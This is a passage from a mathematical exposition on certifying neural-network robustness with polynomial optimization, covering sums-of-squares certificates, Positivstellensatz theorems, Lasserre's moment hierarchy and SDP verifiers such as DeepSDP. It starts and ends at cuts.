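The last row does not mean that the property fails. It means only that no correct proof of $m \ge 0.2$ exists.

Some papers state the problem as a maximization instead. Azuma and colleagues, for instance, maximize an output and look for the smallest $\gamma$ that makes $\gamma - f$ nonnegative. Replacing $f$ with $-f$ converts one version into the other.

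### When the minimum does not exist

The proof needs a point where $f$ takes its smallest value on $S$. A polynomial is continuous, so such a point exists whenever $S$ is nonempty, closed and bounded. Constraints of the form $g \ge 0$ and $h = 0$ define a closed set. In the encodings above, $S$ is also bounded, because the inputs are bounded and the constraints then bound each neuron's value.

On an unbounded set, the minimum may not exist. For example, on the set of points $(s, t)$ with $st = 1$ and $s \ge 0$, the values of $f = s$ come arbitrarily close to 0 but never reach it. The minimum must then be replaced by the infimum, the greatest lower bound. The maximum over $\lambda$ still exists, because 0 is a valid lower bound. If $f$ has no lower bound, no $\lambda$ is valid, and the infimum and the maximum over $\lambda$ are both $-\infty$ by convention.

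For verification, the main benefit of a closed and bounded set is that a margin that is positive at every point has a positive minimum. Suppose the constant in the running example is 0.5 instead of 0.6, and the inputs are restricted to $-1 \le u < \tfrac12$. The margin is 0.5 for $u \le 0$ and $\tfrac12 - u$ after that, so it is positive for every allowed input. But it approaches 0 as $u$ approaches $\tfrac12$, so no positive $\lambda$ is a valid lower bound, even though the property holds. Including the endpoint makes the set closed and adds an input, $u = \tfrac12$, where the two classes tie.

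Some papers, such as *Positivity certificates and polynomial optimization on non-compact semialgebraic sets* (2019), require $f - \lambda > 0$ instead of $f - \lambda \ge 0$. The value of the bound $\tau$ is the same, but if $f$ reaches its minimum, $\lambda = \tau$ no longer qualifies, so $\tau$ is a supremum rather than a maximum.

### From a worst input to a proof

One way to use the left side of the identity is to search $S$ for the worst input. Standard nonlinear optimization does this, but it can guarantee only a local minimizer, as Laurent points out in *Optimization over Polynomials*. In the running example, a gradient method that starts at $u = -\tfrac12$ stops at a margin of 0.6 because the margin is flat there. Lasserre (2018) adds in *The Moment-SOS hierarchy* that such methods gain little from $f$ and the constraints being polynomials.

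The right side replaces finding the worst input with proving a bound that holds for every input. The value 0.6 is not a solution, because $m - 0.6$ is negative at $u = \tfrac12$. Lasserre uses this form because it excludes such values, which ensures that $\tau$ is the global minimum.

The new problem has one unknown, $\lambda$, which is also its linear objective. Each point $z$ of $S$ adds one linear constraint, $\lambda \le f(z)$. *Convergence rate for linear minimizer-estimators in the moment-sum-of-squares hierarchy* (2025) describes this as a linear problem with an "infinite dimensional constraint". Keeping only finitely many of the constraints would amount to testing. For example, with only the constraints from $u = 0$ and $u = 1$, the largest $\lambda$ would be 0.6.

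A proof has to handle all the constraints together, and this is where the polynomials help. Let $P(S)$ be the set of polynomials, up to some fixed degree, that are nonnegative on $S$. If $p$ and $q$ belong to $P(S)$, then so does $ap + bq$ for any numbers $a, b \ge 0$. This makes $P(S)$ a convex cone, and the problem becomes

$$\max \ \lambda \quad \text{subject to} \quad f - \lambda \in P(S).$$

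The cone is convex even if $S$ is not. In the running example, $S$ is a bent curve that contains the points $(u, y_1, y_2) = (-1, 0, 0)$ and $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$ but not their midpoint $(-\tfrac14, \tfrac14, 0)$, where the first neuron would have a positive value despite a negative pre-activation. A polynomial of degree at most two in these three variables has ten coefficients. Requiring it to be nonnegative at a given point is a linear inequality in those coefficients, and any collection of linear inequalities, even an infinite one, defines a convex set.

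In the simplest case, $S = [-1, 1]$ and the polynomials have the form $a + bu$. Such a polynomial is nonnegative on $S$ exactly when $a \ge |b|$, so $P(S)$ is a wedge in the $(a, b)$ plane. For $f = u$, the polynomial $f - \lambda$ has $a = -\lambda$ and $b = 1$. As $\lambda$ grows, this point moves along the line $b = 1$ and leaves the wedge once $\lambda$ exceeds $-1$, the minimum of $u$ on $S$.

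### Testing membership in the cone is hard

Convexity makes a problem tractable only if one can test efficiently whether a point belongs to the convex set. For $P(S)$ this is hard in general. Laurent illustrates the difficulty with the partition problem, which is NP-complete: given positive integers $a_1, \dots, a_n$, decide whether they split into two groups with equal sums. Consider

$$f(x) = \Big(\sum_i a_i x_i\Big)^2 + \sum_i (x_i^2 - 1)^2$$

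on the whole of $\mathbb{R}^n$. This polynomial is never negative, and it is zero exactly when every $x_i$ is $1$ or $-1$ and the signed sum vanishes, which describes an equal split. For the integers 1, 2 and 3, the point $(1, 1, -1)$ gives zero.

A membership test would settle every such case. Let $A = a_1 + \dots + a_n$, and suppose no equal split exists. At any point $x$, let $r = \sqrt{f(x)}$. Each $x_i$ is within $r$ of $1$ or $-1$, and $|\sum_i a_i x_i| \le r$. Rounding every $x_i$ to the nearer of $1$ and $-1$ changes the sum by at most $rA$, so the rounded sum is at most $r(1 + A)$ in absolute value. The rounded sum is a nonzero integer, so $r(1 + A) \ge 1$ and $f(x) \ge 1/(1 + A)^2$. Hence $f - 1/(1 + A)^2$ is nonnegative everywhere if and only if the integers have no equal split.

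The reformulation therefore moves the difficulty of verification from the search over inputs to the test of membership in $P(S)$. *Dual certificates of primal cone membership* (2025) describes the usual remedy, which is to replace $P(S)$ with a smaller convex cone that has an efficient membership test, such as one built from sums of squares. If $f - \lambda$ belongs to the smaller cone, it also belongs to $P(S)$, so $\lambda$ is still a valid lower bound. However, the largest $\lambda$ found this way may be lower than $\tau$.

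### The same minimum as an average

A probability measure $\mu$ on $S$ distributes a total weight of one over the points of $S$, and $\int f \, d\mu$ is the average of $f$ under that weighting. Minimizing this average also gives $\tau$:

$$\tau = \min_\mu \int_S f \, d\mu.$$

Magron and Wang (2022), in *Sparse Polynomial Optimization*, prove this in two steps. If a measure puts all its weight on a minimizer $z^*$, the average of $f$ is $\tau$. No measure gives a lower average, because $f$ is at least $\tau$ wherever the measure has weight.

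The average is linear in $\mu$ and depends only on the averages of the monomials in $f$, which are called moments. In the running example, the average margin is $0.6 - e_1 + 2e_2$, where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the averages of $y_1$ and $y_2$. As $u$ runs from $-1$ to $1$, the pair $(y_1, y_2)$ stays at $(0, 0)$ until $u = 0$, then moves in straight lines to $(\tfrac12, 0)$ and on to $(1, \tfrac12)$. The possible values of $(e_1, e_2)$ fill the triangle with these three points as corners. A linear function on a triangle takes its smallest value at a corner. The values at the corners are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.6, so the smallest average margin is 0.1.

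Lasserre points out that the problem over measures and the problem over $\lambda$ are duals in the sense of linear programming. If $\lambda$ is valid, averaging $f - \lambda \ge 0$ under any measure gives $\lambda \le \int f \, d\mu$, which proves half of the duality. The problem over measures is no easier in general, because recognizing which lists of moments come from a measure on $S$ is also hard, as *Engineering and Business Applications of Sum of Squares Polynomials* (2019) explains.

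Minimizing over fewer measures can raise the minimum but never lower it. *The Moment-SOS hierarchy and the Christoffel-Darboux kernel* (2020) obtains upper bounds on $\tau$ this way, by admitting only measures whose density is a sum of squares. An attack also gives an upper bound, because it uses a single measure that puts all its weight on one input. A verifier needs a lower bound, so it must admit extra lists of averages that no measure produces. For instance, bounding each neuron separately in the running example admits the pair $(e_1, e_2) = (1, 0)$, which lies outside the triangle and gives the weak bound $-0.4$.

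### The same question as emptiness

One can also ask whether the set of violations

$$\{z \in S : f(z) \le 0\}$$

contains any point. With an exact encoding, the classifier is robust against the competing class if and only if this set is empty. More generally, $\lambda$ is valid exactly when no point of $S$ satisfies $f(z) < \lambda$. A procedure that could decide emptiness for every $\lambda$ would therefore also find $\tau$ to any accuracy, by halving an interval that contains it.

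To show that an output never exceeds a number $\gamma$, Newton and Papachristodoulou prove that the set of points satisfying the constraints with an output above $\gamma$ is empty, and then minimize $\gamma$. When Yang and colleagues ran a mixed-integer solver for comparison, they added $f \le 0$ to its constraints because deciding whether an attack exists is easier than computing the exact minimum. However, a plain emptiness test returns only yes or no, while a bound also shows the margin by which the property holds.

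### Why verifiers use lower bounds

A valid $\lambda$ proves the bound no matter how it was found. If a solver stops early or follows a heuristic, the result is at worst a weaker lower bound, whereas a search for the worst input proves no lower bound if it stops early. But $\lambda$ must be exactly valid, and solvers work in floating-point arithmetic, so a tiny $\lambda$ may be positive only because of rounding. Yang and colleagues note that interval arithmetic can enclose such errors and make the bound rigorous.

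Certification also does not require the exact minimum. For the margin in the running example, any valid $\lambda$ above 0 is enough, so the bound can fall below the minimum by any amount less than 0.1. This tolerance shrinks as the radius grows, because enlarging the input set can only lower $\tau$, and is zero when the worst input reaches the decision boundary.

The form is general, since $f$ and $S$ can come from any of the activation functions and norms above. Newton and Papachristodoulou present this as an advantage over frameworks that treat one activation function at a time, and they handle ReLU, sigmoid and tanh together. Yang and colleagues only had to replace the input constraints to move from a box to a Euclidean ball. But the bounds are not equally good in every case, since the constraints for sigmoid and tanh only enclose the curves. Other methods are also general. Newton and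 Papachristodoulou mention that CROWN, a bound propagation method, works for general activation functions, and the mixed-integer solver in Yang and colleagues' comparison also accepted the ball, as a nonlinear constraint.

The most distinctive benefit is a proof that others can check without repeating the search. Magron and Wang give a small example with $f = x_1 x_2$ on the square $[0, 1]^2$:

$$x_1 x_2 + \tfrac18 = \tfrac12\big(x_1 + x_2 - \tfrac12\big)^2 + \tfrac12 x_1(1 - x_1) + \tfrac12 x_2(1 - x_2).$$

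Multiplying out the right side confirms the identity. Every term on the right is nonnegative on the square, so $-\tfrac18$ is a valid lower bound, though not a tight one, because the true minimum is 0. These steps check only the algebra, not the encoding.

The main weakness is that failing to find a $\lambda$ above 0 can be inconclusive. If the search covered all of $P(S)$ and the encoding were exact, this failure would prove that some allowed input has a margin of zero or less. A practical search covers only a smaller cone, so it may fail just because that cone is too small. Yang and colleagues tested 100 images, allowing every pixel to change by 1 on the 0 to 255 scale. Their relaxation proved 21 images robust and the mixed-integer solver proved 50, so the relaxation failed on at least 29 images that had no counterexample. After a failure, the verifier still has to find a violating input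 or a stronger proof.

### Vacuous certificates

If $S$ is empty, every $\lambda$ is a valid lower bound, because $f - \lambda \ge 0$ holds vacuously on $S$. If the network has at least one allowed input, a correct encoding gives a nonempty $S$, but an encoding error can make $S$ empty.

Suppose that someone adds the correct, though loose, bound $y_2 \le 1$ to the running example and enters it backwards, as $y_2 - 1 \ge 0$. The second neuron never exceeds $\tfrac12$, so no point satisfies all the constraints. The following identity confirms this:

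$$-1 = (y_2 - u)^2 + (y_2 - 1)^2 + (1 - u^2) + 3(y_2 - 1) - 2\,y_2\big(y_2 - u + \tfrac12\big).$$

At a feasible point, the last term would be zero and all the others nonnegative, so $-1$ would be nonnegative. Newton and Papachristodoulou use certificates of this kind, with $-1$ on the left, to prove that a set is empty.

The same identity "proves" any bound at all. For an arbitrary $\lambda$, let $p = m - \lambda$. Then

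$$p = \Big(\frac{p + 1}{2}\Big)^2 + (-1)\Big(\frac{p - 1}{2}\Big)^2.$$

If we replace the factor $-1$ with the right-hand side of the previous identity, we can write $p$ as a combination of squares and constraints that is nonnegative wherever the constraints hold. With $\lambda = 1000$, this is a certificate that the margin is at least 1000, and every step of the algebra is correct.

If $S$ is empty by mistake, a solver that maximizes $\lambda$ may reveal the error by reporting that the problem is unbounded. An emptiness test does not reveal it, because the test returns the same result as it would for a property that holds on a nonempty $S$.

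The earlier test for wrong constraints also guards against this. If one known input, usually the original image $\bar{x}$, and its neuron values satisfy all the constraints, $S$ is not empty. In the example, $u = 0$ gives $y_2 = 0$, which violates $y_2 - 1 \ge 0$ and exposes the error.

A valid $\lambda$ for the correct $S$ cannot exceed the margin at a known input, so comparing the two can also catch errors that remove only part of $S$. With the wrong bias in the earlier example, the encoded minimum was 0.6, but running the network at $u = \tfrac12$ gives a margin of 0.1.

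## Proving a lower bound with sums of squares

Testing whether a polynomial is nonnegative on $S$ is hard in general, so verifiers look for polynomials whose form guarantees that they are nonnegative. A sum of squares (SOS), $r_1^2 + \dots + r_N^2$ with polynomials $r_i$, is never negative, and a semidefinite program can find the $r_i$. Sums of squares can be combined with the constraints that define $S$ to prove lower bounds on a polynomial over $S$.

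### Gram matrices

A semidefinite program (SDP) optimizes a linear function of a symmetric matrix $Q$, subject to linear constraints on the entries of $Q$ and the constraint that $Q$ is positive semidefinite. The latter, written $Q \succeq 0$, means that $c^\top Q c \ge 0$ for every vector $c$, or equivalently that $Q$ has no negative eigenvalue.

To see how an SOS test becomes an SDP, take the polynomial

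$$p(s,t) = s^4 - s^2t^2 + t^4.$$

If $p$ is a sum of squares $r_i^2$, every $r_i$ is a combination of $s^2$, $st$ and $t^2$. A term of higher or lower degree in some $r_i$ would leave a term of degree other than four in the sum, because the leading parts of squares cannot cancel, and neither can the lowest parts. With $v = (s^2, st, t^2)^\top$, we look for a symmetric matrix $Q$ such that $p = v^\top Q v$. Comparing coefficients gives five linear equations:

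$$q_{11} = 1, \quad 2q_{12} = 0, \quad q_{22} + 2q_{13} = -1, \quad 2q_{23} = 0, \quad q_{33} = 1.$$

The third equation has two unknowns because $s^2 \cdot t^2$ and $st \cdot st$ are the same monomial. This leaves one free number $c$:

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -c \\ 0 & 2c - 1 & 0 \\ -c & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Every $c$ reproduces $p$, but $Q$ is positive semidefinite only if $2c - 1 \ge 0$ and $1 - c^2 \ge 0$, so $c$ must lie between $\tfrac12$ and 1. The two ends of this range give two different decompositions:

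$$p = (s^2 - t^2)^2 + (st)^2 = \big(s^2 - \tfrac12 t^2\big)^2 + \tfrac34 t^4.$$

The choice $c = 0$ proves nothing, since it has $-1$ on the diagonal. The SDP solver's task is to find a suitable $c$.

Let $v_d$ be the vector of all $\binom{n+d}{d}$ monomials of degree at most $d$ in $n$ variables. A polynomial $f$ of degree at most $2d$ is SOS if and only if $f = v_d^\top G v_d$ for some $G \succeq 0$, called a Gram matrix of $f$. If $f = \sum_i r_i^2$ with $r_i = c_i^\top v_d$, then $G = \sum_i c_i c_i^\top$ is such a matrix. Conversely, given such a $G$, scaling its orthonormal eigenvectors by the square roots of their eigenvalues gives vectors $c_i$ with $G = \sum_i c_i c_i^\top$, so $f = \sum_i (c_i^\top v_d)^2$.

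Each coefficient of $f$ contributes one linear equation in the entries of $G$. Replacing $f$ with $f - \lambda$ changes only the equation for the constant term, which is also linear in $\lambda$. The SDP can therefore maximize $\lambda$ while finding the squares.

### Nonnegative polynomials that are not sums of squares

A polynomial of degree two that is nonnegative everywhere is always SOS. In higher degrees this fails, as Hilbert showed in 1888. The standard example, which Newton and Papachristodoulou also mention, is Motzkin's polynomial

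$$M(s,t) = s^4t^2 + s^2t^4 - 3s^2t^2 + 1.$$

It is nonnegative because the arithmetic mean of $s^4t^2$, $s^2t^4$ and 1 is at least their geometric mean, $s^2t^2$. Its minimum is 0, at the four points where $|s| = |t| = 1$.

Suppose that $M = \sum_i r_i^2$. The $r_i$ have degree at most three. On the line $t = 0$ the polynomial $M$ is constant, so every $r_i$ is constant there, and the same holds on the line $s = 0$. So no $r_i$ contains a pure power of $s$ or $t$, which leaves

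$$r_i = a_i + b_i\,st + c_i\,s^2t + d_i\,st^2.$$

The coefficient of $s^2t^2$ in $\sum_i r_i^2$ is then $\sum_i b_i^2$, which cannot be $-3$. The same argument holds after adding any constant to $M$, so $M - \lambda$ is not SOS for any $\lambda$. The best SOS lower bound over the whole plane is therefore $-\infty$, although the true minimum is 0.

Multiplying $M$ by a suitable square makes it SOS:

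$$(s^2 + t^2)^2 M = s^2t^2(s^2 + t^2 + 1)(s^2 + t^2 - 2)^2 + (s^2 - t^2)^2.$$

The right side splits into four squares after multiplying out the factor $s^2 + t^2 + 1$. As Kim and colleagues recall, Artin proved in 1927 that every nonnegative polynomial is a sum of squares of rational functions, so such a multiplier always exists. Verifiers usually avoid these multipliers because their feasible sets are bounded and a simpler type of certificate is available.

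### Certificates on the feasible set

On a set $S$ with constraints $g_j \ge 0$ and $h_k = 0$, the standard certificate is an identity

$$f - \lambda = \sigma_0 + \sum_{j=1}^m \sigma_j g_j + \sum_{k=1}^l \psi_k h_k,$$

in which $\sigma_0, \dots, \sigma_m$ are SOS and the $\psi_k$ are arbitrary polynomials. At a point of $S$, $\sigma_0$ is nonnegative, each product $\sigma_j g_j$ has two nonnegative factors, and each $\psi_k h_k$ is zero. Hence $f \ge \lambda$ on $S$. Outside $S$ the identity still holds, but the $g_j$ can be negative there, so $f$ may fall below $\lambda$.

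The $\psi_k$ need no sign condition because the equation $h_k = 0$ is equivalent to the two inequalities $h_k \ge 0$ and $-h_k \ge 0$. Every polynomial is a difference of two squares, by the identity used above for vacuous certificates, so $\psi_k h_k$ is the sum of an SOS multiple of $h_k$ and an SOS multiple of $-h_k$.

Magron and Wang's identity for $x_1x_2 + \tfrac18$ on the unit square has this form, with one square as $\sigma_0$ and the constant $\tfrac12$ as the multiplier of both constraints. The quadratic module of the constraints is the set of polynomials $\sigma_0 + \sum_j \sigma_j g_j$, and the ideal of the equations is the set of polynomials $\sum_k \psi_k h_k$.

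### Putinar's theorem and bounds on the neurons

Putinar's theorem guarantees that such certificates exist. If $f - \lambda$ is strictly positive on $S$ and the constraints satisfy the Archimedean condition, then $f - \lambda$ has a certificate of the form above. The condition is that, for some number $N$, the polynomial

$$N - (z_1^2 + \dots + z_n^2)$$

itself has a certificate of this form. So it is not enough for $S$ to be bounded. The constraints must also prove the boundedness in this particular way.

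Bounds on every variable secure the condition. Suppose that interval propagation shows that $z_i$ lies within $\rho_i$ of a centre $c_i$, and we add the constraint $\rho_i^2 - (z_i - c_i)^2 \ge 0$. Then

$$2\rho_i^2 + 2c_i^2 - z_i^2 = 2\big(\rho_i^2 - (z_i - c_i)^2\big) + (z_i - 2c_i)^2,$$

and adding these identities over all inputs and neurons gives the required certificate, with $N = 2\sum_i (\rho_i^2 + c_i^2)$.

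ReLU networks satisfy the condition even without explicit bounds on the neurons, provided that the input constraints are quadratic. For a unit with pre-activation $v$ and value $y$,

$$v^2 - y^2 = (v - y)^2 - 2y(y - v),$$

where the last term is a multiple of the ReLU equation. This certifies $y^2 \le v^2$. Since $v$ is an affine function of the previous layer, a bound on the inputs passes from layer to layer. For sign units the equation $y^2 = 1$ provides the bound directly.

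Two linear inequalities per variable also suffice, but they need a certificate of higher degree. For the interval $[-1, 1]$, for example,

$$1 - u^2 = \tfrac12(1 + u)^2(1 - u) + \tfrac12(1 - u)^2(1 + u),$$

in which each term has degree three.

### Theorems that multiply constraints together

Schmüdgen's theorem and the theorem of Krivine and Stengle need weaker assumptions, but their certificates contain products of constraints. Let $T$ be the set of all sums of terms $\sigma\, g_{j_1} g_{j_2} \cdots g_{j_r}$, in which $\sigma$ is SOS and the factors $g_j$ are distinct. A term may also have no such factors. For a set defined by inequalities alone, the three theorems compare as follows:

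| Theorem | Assumptions | Certificate | Products of constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putinar | Archimedean condition, $f > 0$ on $S$ | $f = \sigma_0 + \sum_j \sigma_j g_j$ | no |
| Schmüdgen | $S$ bounded, $f > 0$ on $S$ | $f \in T$ | yes |
| Krivine–Stengle | $f \ge 0$ on $S$ | $(f^{2\mu} + a_1)f = a_2$ with $a_1, a_2 \in T$ and a whole number $\mu \ge 0$ | yes |

The Krivine–Stengle theorem also characterizes when $S$ is empty. If $S$ is empty, the constant $f = -1$ is vacuously nonnegative on $S$. The certificate then becomes $-(1 + a_1) = a_2$, so $-1 = a_1 + a_2$ belongs to $T$. Conversely, if $-1 \in T$, then $S$ is empty.

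Newton and Papachristodoulou base their verifier on this emptiness test. Their statement of the theorem, however, allows only terms $\sigma_j g_j$, without products, and in that form it is false. Consider the constraints

$$s - 1 \ge 0, \qquad t - 1 \ge 0, \qquad -st \ge 0.$$

No point satisfies all three. With a product, the proof takes one line:

$$-1 = (s - 1)(t - 1) + (s - 1) + (t - 1) + (-st).$$

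No proof exists without products of the constraints. Suppose that $-1 = \sigma_0 + \sigma_1(s - 1) + \sigma_2(t - 1) - \sigma_3 st$. If the highest degree among the four summands is even, it occurs only in $\sigma_0$ and $-\sigma_3 st$, whose leading parts are both nonnegative where $st < 0$ and so cannot cancel. If it is odd, it occurs only in the other two summands, whose leading parts are both nonnegative where $s$ and $t$ are positive, so they cannot cancel either. The highest degree must therefore be 0, the degree of $-1$. This leaves only a constant $\sigma_0 \ge 0$, which cannot equal $-1$. The example also shows that constraints defining a bounded set can violate the Archimedean condition, since the empty set is bounded.

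The formula that Newton and Papachristodoulou later use includes products, as the general test requires. The error does not affect soundness, because a certificate without products still proves that the set is empty. For encodings that satisfy the Archimedean condition, the version without products is also complete, since Putinar's theorem applies to the constant $-1$ on an empty set.

Including all products of the inequalities would be impractical, because $m$ inequalities give $2^m$ products, counting the empty product, and the ReLU encoding of a network with 784 inputs and 1,000 neurons has 2,784 inequalities. A verifier can instead include a few chosen products as additional constraints.

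### Lasserre's hierarchy

Putinar's theorem does not limit the degree of the multipliers. Lasserre's hierarchy, which dates from 2001, sets a limit and raises it step by step. For a relaxation order $d$, let $\tau_d$ be the largest $\lambda$ (strictly, the supremum) for which $f - \lambda$ has a certificate with

$$\deg \sigma_0 \le 2d, \qquad \deg(\sigma_j g_j) \le 2d, \qquad \deg(\psi_k h_k) \le 2d.$$

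Each SOS multiplier has its own Gram matrix, and comparing coefficients gives linear equations, so computing $\tau_d$ is an SDP.

Every certificate proves a valid bound, so $\tau_d \le \tau$. A certificate that meets the degree limit at order $d$ also meets it at order $d + 1$, so the bounds never decrease:

$$\tau_1 \le \tau_2 \le \tau_3 \le \dots \le \tau.$$

Under the Archimedean condition, the lower bounds $\tau_d$ converge to $\tau$. For any $\delta > 0$, the polynomial $f - (\tau - \delta)$ is at least $\delta$ on $S$, so it has a sum-of-squares certificate of some finite degree, and $\tau_d \ge \tau - \delta$ for all sufficiently large $d$. Therefore, if the encoding is exact and the minimum margin is positive, the bound is positive at some finite order, which proves the property.

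The bound often reaches $\tau$ exactly. Yang and colleagues cite a 2014 theorem by Nie that $\tau_d = \tau$ at some finite order for generic problems, meaning all choices of coefficients outside an exceptional set of measure zero. The theorem does not specify which order is enough. A particular network encoding could also fall in the exceptional set, because it fixes most coefficients at zero.

Azuma and colleagues prove that an order-two relaxation is tight for certain one-layer ReLU networks over a box. Each undecided neuron may share inputs with at most one other undecided neuron, and the shared inputs must affect both neurons through a single common quantity. Each neuron in the pair must also have inputs of its own that can switch it on or off whatever values the shared inputs take. The running example fails this last condition because both of its neurons depend only on $u$.

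The size of the matrices limits how far a verifier can raise the order. The Gram matrix of $\sigma_0$ has $\binom{n+d}{d}$ rows. For the three variables of the running example, that is 4 rows at order one, 10 at order two and 20 at order three. For a network with 784 inputs and 1,000 neurons it is

$$\binom{1785}{1} = 1{,}785 \quad \text{at order one and} \quad \binom{1786}{2} = 1{,}594{,}005 \quad \text{at order two.}$$

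The number of equations grows even faster, because each monomial of degree up to $2d$ adds one. For this network there are about 1.6 million at order one and 424 billion at order two. Verifiers can therefore use only order one on large networks, unless they exploit the layer structure to replace the large matrix with smaller ones.

### The moment relaxation

The dual of this SDP searches for averages instead of multipliers. To derive it, take the equation for each monomial $z^\alpha$ in the certificate, multiply it by a number $e_\alpha$, and add up the results. Let $L$ be the linear map that replaces every monomial $z^\alpha$ in a polynomial with $e_\alpha$. The sum is

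$$L(f) - \lambda L(1) = L(\sigma_0) + \sum_j L(\sigma_j g_j) + \sum_k L(\psi_k h_k).$$

If $L(1) = 1$ and the right side is nonnegative for every choice of multipliers, then $\lambda \le L(f)$ for every certificate. This leads to the conditions

$$L(1) = 1, \qquad L(r^2) \ge 0, \qquad L(g_j r^2) \ge 0, \qquad L(h_k q) = 0$$

for all polynomials $r$ and $q$ that keep the degree of the argument at most $2d$. The moment relaxation minimizes $L(f)$ subject to them. A map $L$ that satisfies the conditions is a pseudo-average. It shares these properties with a true average over $S$, but it need not come from any measure on $S$.

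The moment relaxation is again an SDP. If $r = c^\top v_d$, then $L(r^2) = c^\top M_d\, c$, where the moment matrix $M_d = L(v_d v_d^\top)$ contains the pseudo-averages of all products of two monomials in $v_d$. So $L(r^2) \ge 0$ for every $r$ exactly when $M_d \succeq 0$. The conditions on $g_j r^2$ give similar constraints on smaller matrices.

Every true average over $S$ satisfies the conditions, so the optimal value of the moment relaxation is at most $\tau$. By the derivation, it is at least $\tau_d$. It equals $\tau_d$ under mild conditions, for instance if one of the constraints defines a ball that contains $S$. For any single pseudo-average $L$, the value $L(f)$ is an upper bound on $\tau_d$, so no certificate of that order can prove a lower bound greater than $L(f)$.

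### When the solution yields a counterexample

Suppose that the optimal moment matrix has rank one. Since its first entry is $L(1) = 1$, it has the form $M_d = w w^\top$, where the first entry of $w$ is 1 and the next $n$ entries are the coordinates of a point $z^*$. At order one, this means $L(z_i z_j) = z_i^* z_j^*$ for all $i$ and $j$, so the pseudo-average $L(q)$ equals $q(z^*)$ for every polynomial $q$ of degree at most two. At higher orders $d$, the same holds for every polynomial of degree at most $2d$.

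It follows that $g_j(z^*) = L(g_j) \ge 0$ and $h_k(z^*) = L(h_k) = 0$, so $z^*$ belongs to $S$. Also, $f(z^*) = L(f) \le \tau$, so $z^*$ is a global minimizer and the relaxation is tight. If $f$ is a margin, the encoding is exact, and $f(z^*) \le 0$, then the input coordinates of $z^*$ are a real counterexample.

If $f$ has several minimizers, the solver may return a mixture of them, and the rank is then higher. For constraints of degree at most two, the standard test is whether $M_d$ has the same rank as its upper left block, $M_{d-1}$. If both ranks equal $r$, the pseudo-average is a true average of $r$ points of $S$, all of them minimizers, and linear algebra can recover them. At order one the smaller matrix is the number 1, so $M_1$ passes the test only if it has rank one.

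When the test fails, the solution may still help the verifier find a counterexample. The verifier can evaluate the network at the input whose coordinates are the pseudo-averages $L(x_{0,j})$, if that input is allowed, or start an attack from there. Any allowed input with a margin of zero or less is a counterexample, however it was found. The verifier must also evaluate the network after solving an inexact encoding, such as one with sector constraints, because $z^*$ may contain neuron values that the network never produces.

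### Two verifiers that work at order one

In the first SDP verifier for ReLU networks with any number of layers, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, solve an order-one moment relaxation. Their matrix $P$ has one row for the constant 1, one for each input $x_j$ and one for each neuron value $z_i$. For a hidden layer without biases, $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$, and inputs between $l$ and $u$, they require $P \succeq 0$, $P[1] = 1$ and

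$$
\begin{aligned}
& P[z] \ge 0, \qquad P[z] \ge W P[x], \qquad \operatorname{diag} P[zz^\top] = \operatorname{diag}\big(W P[xz^\top]\big), \\
& \operatorname{diag} P[xx^\top] \le (l + u) \odot P[x] - l \odot u.
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $P[z]$ contains the pseudo-averages of the neuron values, $P[xz^\top]$ contains those of the products $x_j z_i$, and the other blocks follow the same pattern. The constraints come from applying $L$ to the three ReLU constraints and the quadratic box constraints. For deeper networks, Raghunathan and colleagues also include interval bounds on every neuron, in the same quadratic form. They maximize the competing class's score minus the correct class's score, so negating their upper bound gives a lower bound on the margin.

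A geometric picture explains what the relaxation gives up. A positive semidefinite matrix is a table of inner products between vectors, so the relaxation replaces the number 1 with a unit vector $\vec e$, and each variable with a vector whose component along $\vec e$ is its pseudo-average. For one neuron $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, the equation $z(z - x) = 0$ becomes $\vec z \cdot (\vec z - \vec x) = 0$, which places $\vec z$ on the sphere with diameter $\vec x$. The largest possible pseudo-average of $z$ is therefore

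$$\tfrac12\big(\vec x \cdot \vec e + \|\vec x\|\big).$$

This equals $\max(x, 0)$ if $\vec x$ is parallel to $\vec e$. The more $\vec x$ deviates from that direction, the weaker the bound.

For a single neuron, the usual linear relaxation is at least as tight as the SDP. It bounds $z$ from above by the line between the two ends of the ReLU graph. If $x$ lies between $-1$ and 3 and has a pseudo-average of 0, the line gives $z \le 0.75$ and the SDP gives $z \le \tfrac12\sqrt3$, about 0.87. The two bounds coincide if the interval is symmetric around zero.

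The SDP gains its advantage over the linear relaxation by constraining several neurons jointly. Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate this by maximizing $z_1 + z_2$, where $z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$, $z_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and both inputs lie in $[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]$. The true maximum is $2\varepsilon$. The linear relaxation bounds each neuron separately and gives $3\varepsilon$. In the SDP, the vectors for $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ have squared lengths that add up to $2\|\vec x_1\|^2 + 2\|\vec x_2\|^2 \le 4\varepsilon^2$, so they cannot both reach the length $2\varepsilon$ that the interval bounds allow. The resulting bound is $(1 + \sqrt2)\varepsilon$, about $2.41\varepsilon$.

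The difference grows with the number of inputs. For the sum of $m$ hidden neurons with random weights of $\pm1$ and $d$ inputs in $[-1, 1]$, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the linear bound is at least $\tfrac12 md$, while the SDP bound is, with high probability, at most a constant times $m\sqrt d + d\sqrt m$. They tested three networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1. The SDP failed to certify between 18% and 20% of the images on each network, while the linear relaxation failed on 22%, 97% and 100%.

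DeepSDP searches for multipliers instead of averages. To verify a network, Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, look for matrices $P$ and $Q$ that satisfy

$$M_{\mathrm{in}}(P) + M_{\mathrm{mid}}(Q) + M_{\mathrm{out}}(S) \preceq 0,$$

which means that the negative of the left side is positive semidefinite. (The letters are theirs, and $S$ here is a given matrix, not the feasible set.) The first term contains multiples of the input constraints and the second contains multiples of the activation constraints. The third describes the property, as a quadratic expression that must not be positive.

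Multiplying the inequality from both sides by the vector of all variables and the constant 1 turns each matrix into a quadratic polynomial. To prove $f \ge \lambda$, one chooses the matrix $S$ so that its polynomial is $\lambda - f$. If $q_{\mathrm{in}}$ and $q_{\mathrm{mid}}$ are the polynomials of the first two terms, then $q_{\mathrm{in}} + q_{\mathrm{mid}} + \lambda - f$ is never positive, so its negative is a quadratic SOS polynomial $\sigma_0$. Rearranging gives

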